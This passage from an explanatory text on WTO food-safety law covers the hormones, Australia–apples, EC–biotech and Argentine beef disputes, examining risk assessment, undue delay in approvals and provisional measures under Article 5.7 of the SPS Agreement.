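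There was even less evidence on the sixth hormone, MGA. Codex had no standard for it, and none of the studies of meat residues covered it. Europe argued that MGA mimics progesterone, so the monographs on that family of hormones should apply. The Appellate Body replied that the monographs did not show how closely MGA resembled the other hormones or how its residues would affect people who ate them. The United States and Canada said they had assessed MGA themselves, but they refused to submit the assessments because the material was proprietary and confidential. Europe objected, with some reason, that the complaining states were withholding the best evidence. It still lost on MGA, because a state that bans a substance needs a risk assessment to base the ban on, and Europe had none for MGA.

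### How "negligible" risks added up in the apples case

Australia's assessment of apples from New Zealand examined the right risks in great detail and found them too high. The question was whether its estimates were credible.

Australia had banned the apples in 1921, after fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees, became established in Auckland. New Zealand's written submission to the Appellate Body (2010) noted that Australia rejected three requests for access between 1986 and 1995. After a fourth request in January 1999, Australian officials took almost eight years to complete an import risk analysis. In 2007 Australia agreed to admit the apples under a long list of conditions, which New Zealand challenged.

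The WTO Appellate Body described how the analysts had estimated the risk of fire blight:

1. They assumed that Australia would import between 50 million and 400 million apples a year, most likely 150 million.
2. They followed the apples through eight steps, from the orchard to arrival in Australia, and estimated the chance of contamination at each. They concluded that 3.9% of the apples would arrive with the bacterium, which is nearly six million a year.
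3. They estimated how often people would handle or throw away apples near a susceptible plant, how likely the bacterium was to pass from an apple to the plant, and how likely the disease was then to establish itself and spread.
4. A computer program drew values at random from all these ranges, thousands of times, and combined them. The median result was a 4.5% chance of an outbreak each year, or one outbreak every 22 years. The program's range ran from about 0.9% to 18%.
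5. The analysts translated 4.5% into the words "very low", rated the consequences of an outbreak as "high", and looked up the combination in a table, which gave an overall risk of "low".

Australia accepted only risks that were "very low" or less, so "low" was one grade too high. The analysts therefore recommended that the apples come from orchards without symptoms of the disease and be disinfected.

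The problem was in the third step, where the analysts put the probability of the bacterium passing from an apple to a plant in the lowest range on their scale. This range was labelled "negligible", meaning that the event "would almost certainly not occur", and ran from zero to one in a million. The analysts treated every value in the range as equally likely, so the average was one in two million, and nine out of ten values drawn by the program were above one in ten million.

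One in two million sounds negligible. But it was the chance for each apple, and the expected number of events is the chance per apple multiplied by the number of apples. If something has a one in two million chance of happening to each of 150 million apples, it will happen on average

150,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 75 times a year.

Something very like this occurred elsewhere in the analysis. The analysts used a "negligible" range with the same average for the chance that a clean apple would pick up the bacterium while workers packed it on pallets and shipped it. According to New Zealand, Australia admitted that this produced 72 newly contaminated apples a year. (The figure is a little below 75 presumably because some apples were already contaminated.)

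Australia had a reasonable reply on the passage from apple to plant. Far fewer than 150 million apples were involved, since only a contaminated apple that somebody discarded near a host plant could infect it. Six million contaminated apples, at one in two million each, give about three infected plants a year, and fewer once the calculation leaves out apples that never get near a host. So Australia was not predicting dozens of infections. But this does not save the estimate, because any exaggeration in that one chance carries through to the final result. New Zealand calculated what would happen if the top of the range at this step were one in 100 million:

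| | Australia's range | New Zealand's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance per apple | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Average chance per apple | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 200 million |
| Chance of an outbreak each year | 4.5% | 0.045% |
| Expected time between outbreaks | 22 years | 2,220 years |
| Rating of that likelihood | Very low | Extremely low |
| Overall risk, if consequences are "high" | Too high for Australia | Acceptable to Australia |

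With the second range, Australia would have needed no special measures against fire blight. The evidence about apples is the same in both columns.

The analysts used the same scale for the chance per apple and the chance of an outbreak per year, which helps explain the mistake. A one-in-a-million chance of an outbreak in a year is negligible, but the same chance per apple is not when there are 150 million apples. The ranges came from 2001 draft guidelines that were not written for apples, and the Appellate Body observed that they would give very different results for goods traded in different numbers. With imports of only 100,000 units a year, the same "negligible" range would have implied one event every twenty years.

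Australia argued that any match between words and numbers is arbitrary. The argument has some merit. New Zealand's one in 100 million had no more data behind it than Australia's figure, and one of the panel's experts suggested ceilings as low as one in a trillion. The panel found that Australia had not justified its figure and that the figure exaggerated the risk, but it did not choose a number of its own. The Appellate Body agreed, and held that the flaw was enough by itself to put the measures in breach of Articles 5.1, 5.2 and 2.2.

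Another weakness was the analysts' assumption that the bacterium would be present in every orchard that supplied apples, which the panel thought the evidence did not support. Where data were lacking, the six members of the team relied on their expert judgement and explained little about how they derived their figures from the literature. New Zealand pointed out that one of the six owned an apple business and had chaired an industry group that opposed the imports.

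Australia wanted the tribunal to accept these judgements if they fell within a range that scientists could consider legitimate. The Appellate Body refused because that test applies to the scientific evidence, whereas the reasoning built on the evidence must be objective and coherent. This requirement covered the intermediate stages too, since the final result simply combined the intermediate figures. Uncertainty does not excuse a state from meeting it. The words "as appropriate to the circumstances" in Article 5.1 make some allowance for difficulties of method, but a state that chooses to rely on a risk assessment must still carry it out properly.

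The analysis of a second pest, a small fly called the apple leafcurling midge, had similar faults. The analysts first estimated that 4.1% of the apples would carry the midge. Data that New Zealand supplied in 2005 gave 0.13%, about thirty times less, yet the estimated chance that the midge would become established fell only from 73% to 51%. The panel found that the analysts had not properly considered how many cocoons contained live insects, or how rarely the adults would find a mate, given that they live for a few days and emerge over a long period. The analysts had also failed to work out which parts of Australia had a suitable climate.

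Australia said it had used numbers to make the analysis more transparent, and they did allow others to find the mistake. The treaty does not require numbers, and a purely verbal assessment might have made the same exaggeration harder to find. Australia ended its ban in 2011 (Lewis 2011, *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*).

### Severity and public values

A small chance of a terrible outcome may deserve more caution than a larger chance of a mild one. The legal scholar Joanne Scott argues that the hormones ruling leaves too little room for this. On Scott's reading, a state must always produce evidence from studies of the precise issue that the risk is more than theoretical. This threshold stays the same no matter how severe the harm would be, what citizens want, or how little they would lose without the product. Where science neither proves a risk nor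 rules it out, Scott thinks people can rationally disagree about whether to tolerate the uncertainty, and that a society's culture and politics will properly influence the answer.

The ruling is more flexible about severity than this suggests. The Appellate Body said that a minority opinion is especially likely to be enough where the risk is life-threatening and people see it as clear and imminent, so a grave danger can make up for some lack of scientific agreement. But the hormones case itself was about cancer, which Europeans plainly feared, and the Appellate Body did not ask whether that should make it easier to rely on Lucier's estimate. Perhaps it did not regard a cancer that might appear decades later as imminent. In any case, the concession helps only a state that has specific evidence from a respectable minority of scientists.

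Severity matters more for pests because the definition requires the state to consider the consequences. In Australia's analysis, fire blight was an unacceptable risk despite its "very low" likelihood because its consequences were "high". The Appellate Body did not object to combining likelihood and consequences in this way. A state can therefore insist on more protection against a worse pest, but it still has to estimate the likelihood properly.

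Scott's argument about public values is stronger. Assessors may consider factors that a laboratory cannot measure, but only if they bear on health. A simple dislike of added hormones can influence the level of protection a state chooses, but a strict level of protection cannot justify a measure until an assessment has found some risk. Scott acknowledges that this is partly because the SPS Agreement covers only measures to protect life or health, and Europe had defended its ban only on that basis.

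If the threshold varied with severity and public feeling, a government could defend almost any ban by naming a severe enough disease, because every food carries some theoretical uncertainty. To prevent that, a tribunal would have to decide how severe the disease was and how much consumers would miss the product. Those are political judgements, and critics of the WTO already think its tribunals make too many of them.

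*Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* argues, against some scholars who find the existing test harsh, that the Appellate Body has taken a "rather sensitive approach" to these disputes. The hormones ruling gives that view some support. Europe might have succeeded with one sound study of residues that found a risk, or with good evidence that farmers were misusing the hormones. It did not have to prove that treated beef had given anyone cancer, or persuade most scientists.

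## Approval systems and delay: the dispute over genetically modified crops

If a product needs official approval, a government can keep it off the market without banning it by leaving the application undecided. The European Communities approved no new genetically modified (GM) products between October 1998 and the summer of 2003, when the United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to a WTO panel. The three had an obvious interest in the outcome. They grew about three-quarters of the world's GM crops by area in 2006, according to Oliva and Zarrilli's *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (2007), a note for the UN Conference on Trade and Development.

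The complaining states made many claims, but they won against the EC's failure to decide only under a short procedural rule. Article 8 of the SPS Agreement requires states to follow Annex C when they run inspection and approval procedures, and paragraph 1(a) of that annex requires them to begin and complete such procedures "without undue delay". No panel had interpreted those words before.

### How Europe approved a GM crop

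From 1990 a directive, 90/220, governed the release of GM organisms in the EC. Directive 2001/18 replaced it in October 2002, and a 1997 regulation covered novel foods, including flour and starch made from GM maize. Authorities assessed each product separately, and could approve it only if they concluded that it posed no risk to health or the environment. Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, describes the stages, and a summary from Taiwan's National Chengchi University (NCCU) adds most of the time limits:

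1. The company applied to the national authority of the member state where it first wanted to sell or release the product.
2. That authority assessed the risks and circulated its assessment. The other member states and the European Commission had 60 days to ask for more information or object.
3. If anyone objected, they had a further 45 days to settle their differences.
4. If they failed, the Commission consulted an EC scientific committee and drafted a decision. A committee of member-state representatives voted on the draft, which needed a qualified majority (a set share of votes weighted by country).
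5. If the committee could not reach that majority, the draft went to the Council of Ministers, which had three months to act.
6. If the Council did not act in time, the Commission was to adopt its own draft.
7. The national authority that had received the application then gave its written consent, and the company could sell the product.

The EC's approval procedure as a whole had no time limit. According to a Canadian government *Chronology*, the EC authorized 18 GM organisms between 1994 and 1998, but none after October 1998. Twelve applications were then waiting, six of them for varieties of canola (a type of oilseed rape) that Canadian farmers already grew commercially.

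In June 1999 the EC's environment ministers reached a political agreement on replacing the 1990 directive. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg thought the compromise too weak and declared that they would take steps to suspend new authorizations until the EC had adopted full rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. The environmental news service edie reported that they wanted to restore public confidence and apply the precautionary principle. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, also wanted no new products released before the new rules, although Germany was not one of the five. According to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999), Trittin told reporters that there would be a de facto moratorium, "though legally-speaking we cannot call it that".

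The voting rules explain only part of what followed. A large enough minority could prevent the committee and then the Council from agreeing, but the Commission was then supposed to adopt its own draft. Approvals would stop altogether only if someone also held applications back before a vote, the Commission did not use this power, or a national authority withheld the final consent. Wüger found applications stuck at various points. Member states repeatedly asked companies for more information. Many companies agreed to meet some of the 2001 directive's requirements before it took effect, then had to update their applications and go through a new assessment once it did. Some products passed every EC stage, but the national authority then did not act.

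### The complaint and the panel's three years

The United States and Canada requested consultations on 13 May 2003, and Argentina followed a day later. The EU called the case "legally misguided, economically unfounded and politically unhelpful", in a statement that Times Higher Education's *WTO case on GMOs* (2003) reprinted. The American government was also worried about sales outside Europe. As Oliva and Zarrilli note, it told the panel that Europe's example had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM products.

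The complaints covered the general moratorium, the handling of 27 individual products, and bans that six member states had imposed on products the EC had already approved. They did not challenge the approval legislation itself.

The EC denied that any moratorium had existed. The panel found that one had, from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the WTO's summary of the findings, which the University of Reading (2006) reproduces. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, by the trade lawyer Sungjoon Cho for the American Society of International Law, is among the accounts that start it in October 1998, the month of the last approval and the start date the complaining states alleged. The five states made their declaration in June 1999. The WTO set up the panel in August 2003, so the finding does not mean that the moratorium ended then.

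The WTO panel judging the delay took more than three years to report, although the rules allow nine months. It was established on 29 August 2003 and published its report on 29 September 2006. All four governments had asked for extra time, and the panel had stopped to consult scientists. Bodansky and Lester (2007) noted in *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* that the report was by far the longest in the WTO's history at that point. Nobody appealed, and the WTO's members adopted the report on 21 November 2006.

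### A moratorium that was not an SPS measure

The complaining states wanted the panel to treat the moratorium as an SPS measure. Every SPS measure needs a risk assessment, so the EC would have needed one that justified holding back all GM products as a group. Wüger, writing before the final report, expected this claim to draw the panel into the general argument about whether GM products are safe. The EC replied that approvals had merely slowed, and that only the approval procedures were SPS measures.

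*EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the WTO's one-page summary of the case, reports that the panel found a moratorium on approvals, as the complaining states had claimed. Five member states, the Commission, or both had prevented final approvals through action or inaction, which amounted to a decision to delay final decisions on all pending applications. The panel agreed with the EC, however, that this decision was not an SPS measure, because it concerned how to run the approval procedure and was not applied to achieve the EC's level of protection. Articles 5.1 and 2.2, on risk assessment and scientific evidence, therefore did not apply. Annex C did apply, because it regulates how states run approval procedures. The panel found that the moratorium had unduly delayed at least one application, which was enough for a breach.

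Cho thought this distinction artificial. The panel had accepted that the approval legislation was an SPS measure, and in a blog post, *Panel Report on EU-Biotech*, Cho argued that the moratorium was simply that legislation as the EC applied it. Cho also pointed out that in the salmon case the Appellate Body had treated Australia's heat-treatment rules as the import ban they amounted to. For an exporter, a five-year suspension is hard to distinguish from a ban.

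But there is a good reason to treat them differently, because a risk assessment supports a conclusion about a product, and the EC had not reached one. Its law still provided for approval of any GM product that passed the assessment, and the EC had not decided that GM products as a class were too dangerous to sell. The delay rule makes a government decide. If it refuses approval, the exporter's state can then demand the risk assessment behind the refusal. The drawback is that the exporter's state may have to win two cases, one after the other.

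Later tribunals have interpreted the delay rule broadly. In the apples case, the Appellate Body held that a state can violate it by failing to act or by taking any action that prevents or impedes a procedure. It also hinted that New Zealand could have challenged the length of Australia's risk analysis, which took almost eight years. In another case, a panel found that an American budget provision caused undue delay by obstructing approval of Chinese poultry.

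### When a delay is undue

The panel defined undue delay as an "unjustifiable loss of time". The reason for a delay therefore matters more than its length, and a panel has to examine each application on its own facts. As Oliva and Zarrilli summarize the test, a state must act as quickly as one could expect in the circumstances, but it may take the time it reasonably needs to determine "with adequate confidence" whether the product meets its health requirements. That time is not undue, provided the requirements themselves comply with WTO law.

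This covers many ordinary delays. If a study leaves out information relevant to the product's safety, officials can ask for it and wait. Relevant information may also emerge late in the procedure, or the applicant may be slow to answer. The United States, which had argued against Europe's delays in 2003, later cited the Biotech report on all three points when it had to defend its own delays.

The panel considered two possible justifications for the general moratorium. The first was that the existing legislation was inadequate, so it made sense to wait for the new rules on labelling and traceability. The panel rejected this because an approval procedure checks a product against the requirements in force, and the EC had not yet adopted the new rules. If officials thought a product needed a label, they could have approved it on condition that it carried one.

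That is persuasive for individual products, though a bit hard on legislators. Governments often discover that a law is inadequate only when they start to apply it, and a condition written into one approval is a poor substitute for a system that traces grain across fifteen countries. But the new rules arrived more than four years after the five states' declaration. If an unfinished bill justified delay, a government could suspend approvals for as long as it kept drafting.

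The other possible justification was that the science was still developing and called for caution. The panel accepted that a state may be cautious in carrying out its checks, but only within reasonable limits, since otherwise caution would "swallow the discipline" of the delay rule. A state could always wait for more research. Incomplete evidence does not prevent a decision, because the SPS Agreement lets a state act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment. A regulator's reason for waiting is connected with the application if it needs the results of a feeding trial on that particular maize, but not if it is waiting for genetics in general to mature.

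This does not outlaw every moratorium. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* includes a reading of the interim report by the campaign group Third World Network, which stressed that even a general moratorium might be justifiable in some circumstances. A newly discovered hazard common to all GM crops would presumably be such a case.

### Individual applications

The panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 product procedures. One of the other three concerned a GM potato whose application had been pending for more than seven years. The panel found that the complaining states had not sufficiently shown this delay to be undue, and that its length alone did not prove it. The panel did not find that seven years was reasonable.

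A later application, for beef, shows how a delay claim works stage by stage. In November 2002 Argentina asked the United States to readmit fresh beef from northern Argentina, which it had allowed in from 1997 to 2001. Foot-and-mouth disease was the obstacle. More than a decade later Argentina was still waiting, and it brought a WTO case. The two governments' accounts, as the WTO panel report on that dispute records them, agree on most of the events but not on who was to blame:

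- In October 2003 American officials sent further questions. Argentina took over a year to answer, which the United States counted against it.
- Outbreaks in 2003 and 2006 changed the facts. The United States said that they raised doubts about Argentina's ability to control the disease and required a revised analysis.
- American officials visited after the 2006 outbreak. Argentina said that they then asked for nothing more and took no further action for over six years.
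- For some months in 2009 an American budget law withheld the money needed to authorize meat imports from Argentina. Argentina called this political interference. The United States answered that officials could still review the request.
- In September 2010 officials wrote that they were drafting a rule to allow the beef in. Argentina took this to mean that they had all the information they needed, which the United States denied.
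- In March 2013 the United States asked for another visit, which took place that November. It blamed Argentina for the eight months in between.

Under the Biotech test, the eleven years are only the starting point. The year Argentina spent answering questions does not count against the United States, and a new outbreak is a good reason to look again. The years after the 2006 visit are much harder to justify, because Argentina, by its own account, had no questions left to answer. The panel found that the United States had delayed unduly.

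Argentina also cited other approvals for comparison. Chile and the European Union had reopened their markets promptly after the outbreaks, and the United States itself had cleared Uruguay in two years. The United States replied that states need different information and accept different levels of risk, so another country's speed proves little. That is a fair answer about Chile and the EU, but it does not explain the Uruguay decision, in which the same American officials were presumably applying the same standard.

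### Treaties that some of the parties had not joined

Europe also relied on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty on trade in living GM organisms. The protocol lets a country restrict imports of such an organism even when the science about its possible harm is uncertain. It also generally gives governments 270 days to decide, which they can extend by asking for more information. Europe cited these provisions to show that its caution and its requests for data were normal.

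The panel declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. Its report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), begins with Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of other relevant international rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". The protocol came into force on 11 September 2003, two weeks after the WTO set up the panel. The EC had joined it, but Argentina and Canada had signed without ratifying it, and the United States had not signed it. The panel also declined to apply the older Convention on Biological Diversity, because the United States had signed it in 1993 but never ratified it.

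None of the three complaining states was a party to the protocol, and the panel could have decided the point on that ground alone. But it also considered who "the parties" in Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention are. It noted that the convention refers elsewhere to "one or more parties" and to "the parties to a dispute", but uses neither phrase in that provision. It concluded that "the parties" means all the parties to the treaty being interpreted, which here meant every WTO member. On that reading, a panel need not consider an environmental treaty in any WTO dispute if even one WTO member has not joined it. The panel left open whether it could consider an outside treaty if all the disputing states had joined it and wanted it applied.

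Critics objected mainly to this broader reading. *WTO and MEAs* (2007), a post on a trade law blog, warned that it would make most multilateral environmental agreements useless in WTO disputes. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had been studying how different branches of international law fit together. Its study, which Martti Koskenniemi finalized, openly disagreed with the panel's confidential interim report, which had leaked. According to *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), the study held that an outside treaty can count even if not every WTO member has adopted it. The conclusions the study group adopted collectively were more ambiguous.

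The critics have the better argument on the general question, because taking a rule into account does not make it binding and hardly any treaty includes every WTO member. But their reading would not have helped Europe. Even if "the parties" means only the states in the dispute, three of the four had not joined the protocol, and the panel's strongest argument concerned those three. The panel could not see why a state would agree to have its treaty obligations reinterpreted in light of rules it had chosen not to accept.

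The panel did allow an interpreter to consult outside treaties in another way, like a dictionary, for evidence of what a word ordinarily means, whether or not the disputing states have joined them. It considered the provisions that Europe cited but did not find it necessary or appropriate to rely on them, adding that Europe had not explained their relevance. The protocol might have been awkward for Europe anyway, because it set a general limit of 270 days and the applications had waited for years.

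### What the panel left undecided

The panel did not rule on whether GM products are safe or whether the EC may require approval before they go on sale. It also did not rule on whether the EC's system of assessing each product separately complied with WTO law, mainly because, as *Peter Van den Bossche on Biotech* (2006) explains, the complaining states had not asked it to. Argentina and Canada had argued that GM crops are "like" ordinary ones and deserve equal treatment under GATT, but the panel did not examine that argument. The panel did not tell the EC to approve any products, and a prompt refusal satisfies the delay rule as well as a prompt approval does.

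Even the order to end the moratorium was conditional. The EC had approved two GM products in 2004 and argued that the question no longer mattered. The panel ruled anyway, and told the EC to bring the moratorium into line with its obligations "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. It reasoned that such an informal practice could easily return. Cho objected that the same is true of almost any measure a government has dropped.

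Cho suspected that the whole result was politically motivated. By ruling that the moratorium was not an SPS measure, the panel avoided deciding whether Europe had a scientific basis for it, a decision that would have angered one side or the other. The panel gave the complaining states a finding of undue delay and Europe a finding that it had not breached the rules on risk assessment. Cho doubted that this outcome was worth three years and a thousand pages, and thought that regulators from the two sides could have settled the dispute better by talking.

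Procedural review suited this dispute, though the panel may well have been relieved to avoid ruling on safety. It held the EC to its own approval system, which required a scientific assessment of each product and then a decision. The three panellists could judge whether officials had delayed an application without having to judge the genetics of maize. Europe also kept its right to be stricter than the United States. A ruling that GM products were safe enough to sell would have reassured worried shoppers no more than the EC's own scientific committees had, and it would have confirmed the fear that trade tribunals set health policy.

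This approach hurts exporters whose applications a government would rather not decide. A state that openly refuses a product has to defend a risk assessment, while one that stalls only has to justify the delay. The European Union itself described this problem when it was a third party in the Argentine beef case. It said that if a state may postpone a decision until an application convinces it, the exporter's government may never get a full hearing on the substance. But if the state must refuse instead, someone has to decide when the refusal is due, and the refusal may be pointless if the facts soon change. The EU favored leaving this to panels to decide case by case.

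## Acting when the evidence is insufficient: provisional measures and the precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, a government may act against a possible harm before science has established that the harm is real, provided it is serious enough. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The SPS Agreement does not mention the principle by name, but Article 5.7 lets a state adopt a provisional measure when the scientific evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment. Japan used this article to defend two sets of rules on imported fruit. Europe used it to defend national bans on GM crops, and later its long-standing ban on hormone-treated beef.

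### Precaution in the first hormones case

Europe told the panel in the first hormones case that it was not relying on Article 5.7. Its ban was permanent and, as the United States pointed out ten years later, it maintained that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment. It argued that the precautionary principle had become customary international law (rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as binding), or at least a general principle of law, and that tribunals should therefore interpret the duty to assess risks in light of it. Under this reading, scientists would not all have to agree that a risk existed or how large it was, and WTO members would not all have to judge it the same way. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach", not a "principle". Canada thought it might become law one day but had not yet done so.

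In its January 1998 report, the WTO Appellate Body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle was part of customary international law. It called the question "important, but abstract" and thought it unnecessary, and probably imprudent, to take a position. Scholars disagreed about it. The International Court of Justice had just ruled on a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, and had recognized new environmental norms without naming precaution as one of them.

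The Appellate Body found that the SPS Agreement does not make the precautionary principle a defence for measures that break the agreement's other rules. It said that Article 5.7 reflects the principle, as do the preamble and Article 3.3, which recognise a state's right to exceed international standards. It added that a panel deciding whether there is sufficient evidence for a measure should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with caution where the damage to health could be irreversible. But the principle does not override the requirement of a risk assessment in Articles 5.1 and 5.2, so it could not make up for Europe's lack of one.

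Prévost (2005) concludes that the rulings have confined the precautionary principle almost entirely to Article 5.7. This slightly understates states' freedom to choose their level of protection, but a state without a risk assessment has no other provision to rely on.

### The four conditions

Japan was the first to test the article on appeal. To keep out the codling moth, whose larvae bore into fruit, it would admit American apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts only after a treatment that killed the pest. It also wanted exporters to prove that the treatment worked on each new variety, even if they had already proved it for other varieties of the same fruit. The United States thought one proof for each kind of fruit should be enough.

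In 1999 the WTO Appellate Body agreed with the panel that Japan had no sufficient evidence for this rule. Japan had also invoked Article 5.7, which the Appellate Body called a "qualified exemption" from the duty to have such evidence. It found four conditions in the text:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The state adopts the measure on the basis of the pertinent information that is available.
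3. The state seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. The state reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A state has to meet the first two conditions to adopt a measure and the other two to keep it. Japan argued that the first two were enough to qualify for the exemption, but the Appellate Body held that a measure that fails any of the four is unlawful.

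The panel had therefore been free to start with the last two conditions. Japan failed both, so nobody decided whether the evidence about varieties was insufficient. Japan might have had a case on that point. Dr Ducom, one of the panel's experts, said that experiments had shown differences between varieties several times, although the treatment had proved effective in each confirmatory test. Ducom thought that neither government's position was really scientific. Ducom considered the American assumption that one treatment would work on every variety, including future ones, close to intuition, and regretted that nobody had set up a research programme to test it.

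The information Japan had collected did not address whether a fruit's variety affects how well the treatment works, which was the point of the rule. The panel also found that the missing information would have been relatively easy to collect. The duty to review the rule had existed only since January 1995, but the Appellate Body agreed that Japan had already taken too long. The length of a reasonable period depends on how hard the information is to obtain and on the nature of the measure.

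The WTO Appellate Body described the conditions for provisional measures more fully in 2008, in the later round of the hormones dispute. A state may adopt a provisional measure only if the available information gives some indication that a risk may exist, and the measure must have a rational and objective relationship to that information. The state should be able to identify what evidence is missing and how it will try to obtain it. It must make its best efforts to do so, but it need not guarantee results or predict what its research will show. In an emergency it may act on limited information, and a tribunal should take the emergency into account when judging its later efforts.

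These requirements are fairly lenient about what evidence a state finds but stricter about whether it looks, because a state that never looked could otherwise keep its "provisional" measure for ever.

### Uncertainty is not the same as insufficient evidence

Japan invoked Article 5.7 again a few years later in a dispute over fire blight, the bacterial disease that also worried Australia. Japan admitted American apples only if inspectors checked the orchard at least three times a year and found no fire blight in it or within 500 metres of it. The panel found that the fruit was unlikely to carry the disease to Japan and that the measure was "clearly disproportionate" to the risk. As a fallback, Japan argued that if the evidence was not sufficient to support the measure, it must be insufficient in the sense of Article 5.7.

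The panel rejected Japan's reliance on Article 5.7 because scientists and growers had accumulated 200 years of studies and practical experience of fire blight. Japan replied that some questions remained open. Fire blight had crossed oceans, and nobody had been able to trace how. Japan distinguished "new uncertainty", which arises when somebody identifies a new risk, from "unresolved uncertainty", which remains despite a great deal of research, and argued that Article 5.7 should cover both.

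In 2003 the WTO Appellate Body held that insufficient evidence and scientific uncertainty are "not interchangeable". Evidence is insufficient if it does not allow a state to carry out an adequate risk assessment, either quantitative or qualitative.

In the dispute over Japan's apple imports, there was enough evidence to assess the risk even though some uncertainty remained. Nobody knew how fire blight had travelled from one continent to another, but many good studies had examined whether ripe, healthy-looking apples carry it and found the risk negligible. Japan could assess the risk from the apples it imported without knowing how the disease had spread in the past.

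Suppose inspectors find an unfamiliar bacterium on imported pears, and a few laboratory tests show it can kill local trees. Nobody has measured how often pears carry it or whether it survives cold storage. The evidence suggests some danger but is insufficient to evaluate the likelihood of an outbreak. The importing country could restrict the pears provisionally while it ran the missing tests.

The Appellate Body accepted that Article 5.7 can apply even when scientists have done a lot of research, if that research has not produced reliable results. For example, the evidence on a bacterium could still be insufficient if twenty teams had studied it and contradicted one another because their detection method was poor.

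Uncertainty alone does not trigger Article 5.7, but insufficient evidence does, and evidence is insufficient when uncertainty makes an adequate risk assessment impossible. Japan lost because the remaining uncertainty had little bearing on the question a risk assessment has to answer.

### Nine bans on approved crops

In the dispute over GM crops, the panel also considered national bans on products that the EC had already approved. Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System* reports nine bans in six countries: Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. The bans covered types of maize and oilseed rape, among other products.

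As Wüger explains, EC law itself allowed a member state to provisionally restrict or prohibit an approved GM product on its own territory. The state needed grounds to believe that the product endangered health or the environment, based on new information or on a reassessment of existing information in light of new scientific knowledge. This rule resembles Article 5.7, and the EC defended the member states' bans as provisional measures.

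The panel rejected that defence for all nine. It found nothing in the record to indicate that the evidence was insufficient for a risk assessment, according to a summary by InforMEA, a UN-backed information service on environmental treaties. The bans therefore had to meet the ordinary rules in Articles 5.1 and 2.2, and none did, because no risk assessment supported them. According to a news report reposted by the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale, the main reason was that the EC's own authorities had already assessed the products and found negligible risks or none, so it was hard to argue that the products could not be assessed.

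The EC therefore had to defend its member states' bans against the conclusions of its own approval process. The six governments could have produced their own risk assessments, which could have relied on a respectable minority of scientists. But the panel found that none of the reasons they gave met the definition of a risk assessment.

An existing risk assessment is strong evidence that an assessment is possible, but it is not conclusive, because a later discovery may undermine its data. Europe made this argument about beef in the next dispute.

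### Europe's second attempt to justify the hormone ban

After losing the case in 1998, Europe kept the ban and sought better evidence. Its Scientific Committee on Veterinary Measures relating to Public Health issued an opinion on hormone residues in beef in April 1999 and reviewed it in 2000 and 2002. In the 1999 opinion, the committee concluded that no safe threshold could be set for any of the six hormones, partly because scientists were unsure how much of them the human body produces and how fast it clears them, especially before puberty.

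In September 2003 the EC adopted Directive 2003/74, which split the ban in two. It permanently banned beef from cattle treated with oestradiol-17β, for which the EC now said it had a proper risk assessment. For the other five hormones, the EC said the evidence was insufficient and made the ban provisional under Article 5.7. The change made no practical difference to European shoppers or American ranchers, because beef from cattle treated with any of the six hormones was still banned.

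The EC told the WTO that it had complied with the ruling. The United States and Canada disagreed and kept the sanctions they had imposed in the meantime, so the EC brought a case against them. In March 2008 the panel found that the evidence on the five hormones was sufficient. Scientists had studied the hormones intensively for decades, and JECFA, the expert committee that advises Codex, had assessed all of them. The EC itself had argued in the first case that the evidence was sufficient.

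The panel accepted that good evidence can become insufficient when new studies cast doubt on it. But where international risk assessments exist, it required a "critical mass" of new evidence that calls into question "the fundamental precepts of previous knowledge". Europe objected that a single good study might be enough. It also argued that such a high threshold would not allow for a period when scientists have reason to doubt the old evidence but have not yet replaced it.

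### How evidence can become insufficient again

The Appellate Body reversed the panel in October 2008 because it found the panel's test too inflexible. The panel's wording seemed to require a rare scientific revolution, one that replaces a whole way of thinking, before earlier evidence could become insufficient. Under the Appellate Body's reading, a state may act provisionally if new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment of the risk. Small advances at the margins do not make earlier evidence insufficient, and neither does the possibility of more research, which always exists.

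Even Europe's opponents accepted that this could happen. The United States gave the example of a new risk pathway about which too little was known. Canada mentioned new harmful effects, effects at lower doses than before, and new sources of exposure.

Children's hormone levels show how the test works. JECFA had been reassured partly because residues in treated beef were tiny compared with what the human body produces. In 1994 Klein and colleagues reported a method of measuring oestradiol that was a hundred times more sensitive than the usual one. They used it to show that levels in children before puberty were much lower than scientists had believed. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a serving of treated beef contains one unit of a hormone. If a child's body makes 100 units a day, the beef adds 1%. If a better test shows that the child makes only 5 units, the same beef adds 20%.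 This weakens the comparison that made the beef look safe, though it does not prove that the beef is harmful.

The panel had not found this persuasive. The study had measured only oestradiol, which was not one of the five hormones under the provisional ban, and Europe's own committee had conceded in 2002 that the new methods had not been validated. These are serious objections, but the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2008) records that several of the panel's experts took the findings seriously. Dr Sippell called the new methods a "quantum leap" and thought the available data insufficient. Dr De Brabander could not say that JECFA's data were bad, but he said nobody would know whether they were good until someone checked them with modern methods. Even Dr Boobis, who doubted that the levels were as low as Klein had reported, accepted that boys probably had less oestradiol than scientists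 used to think.

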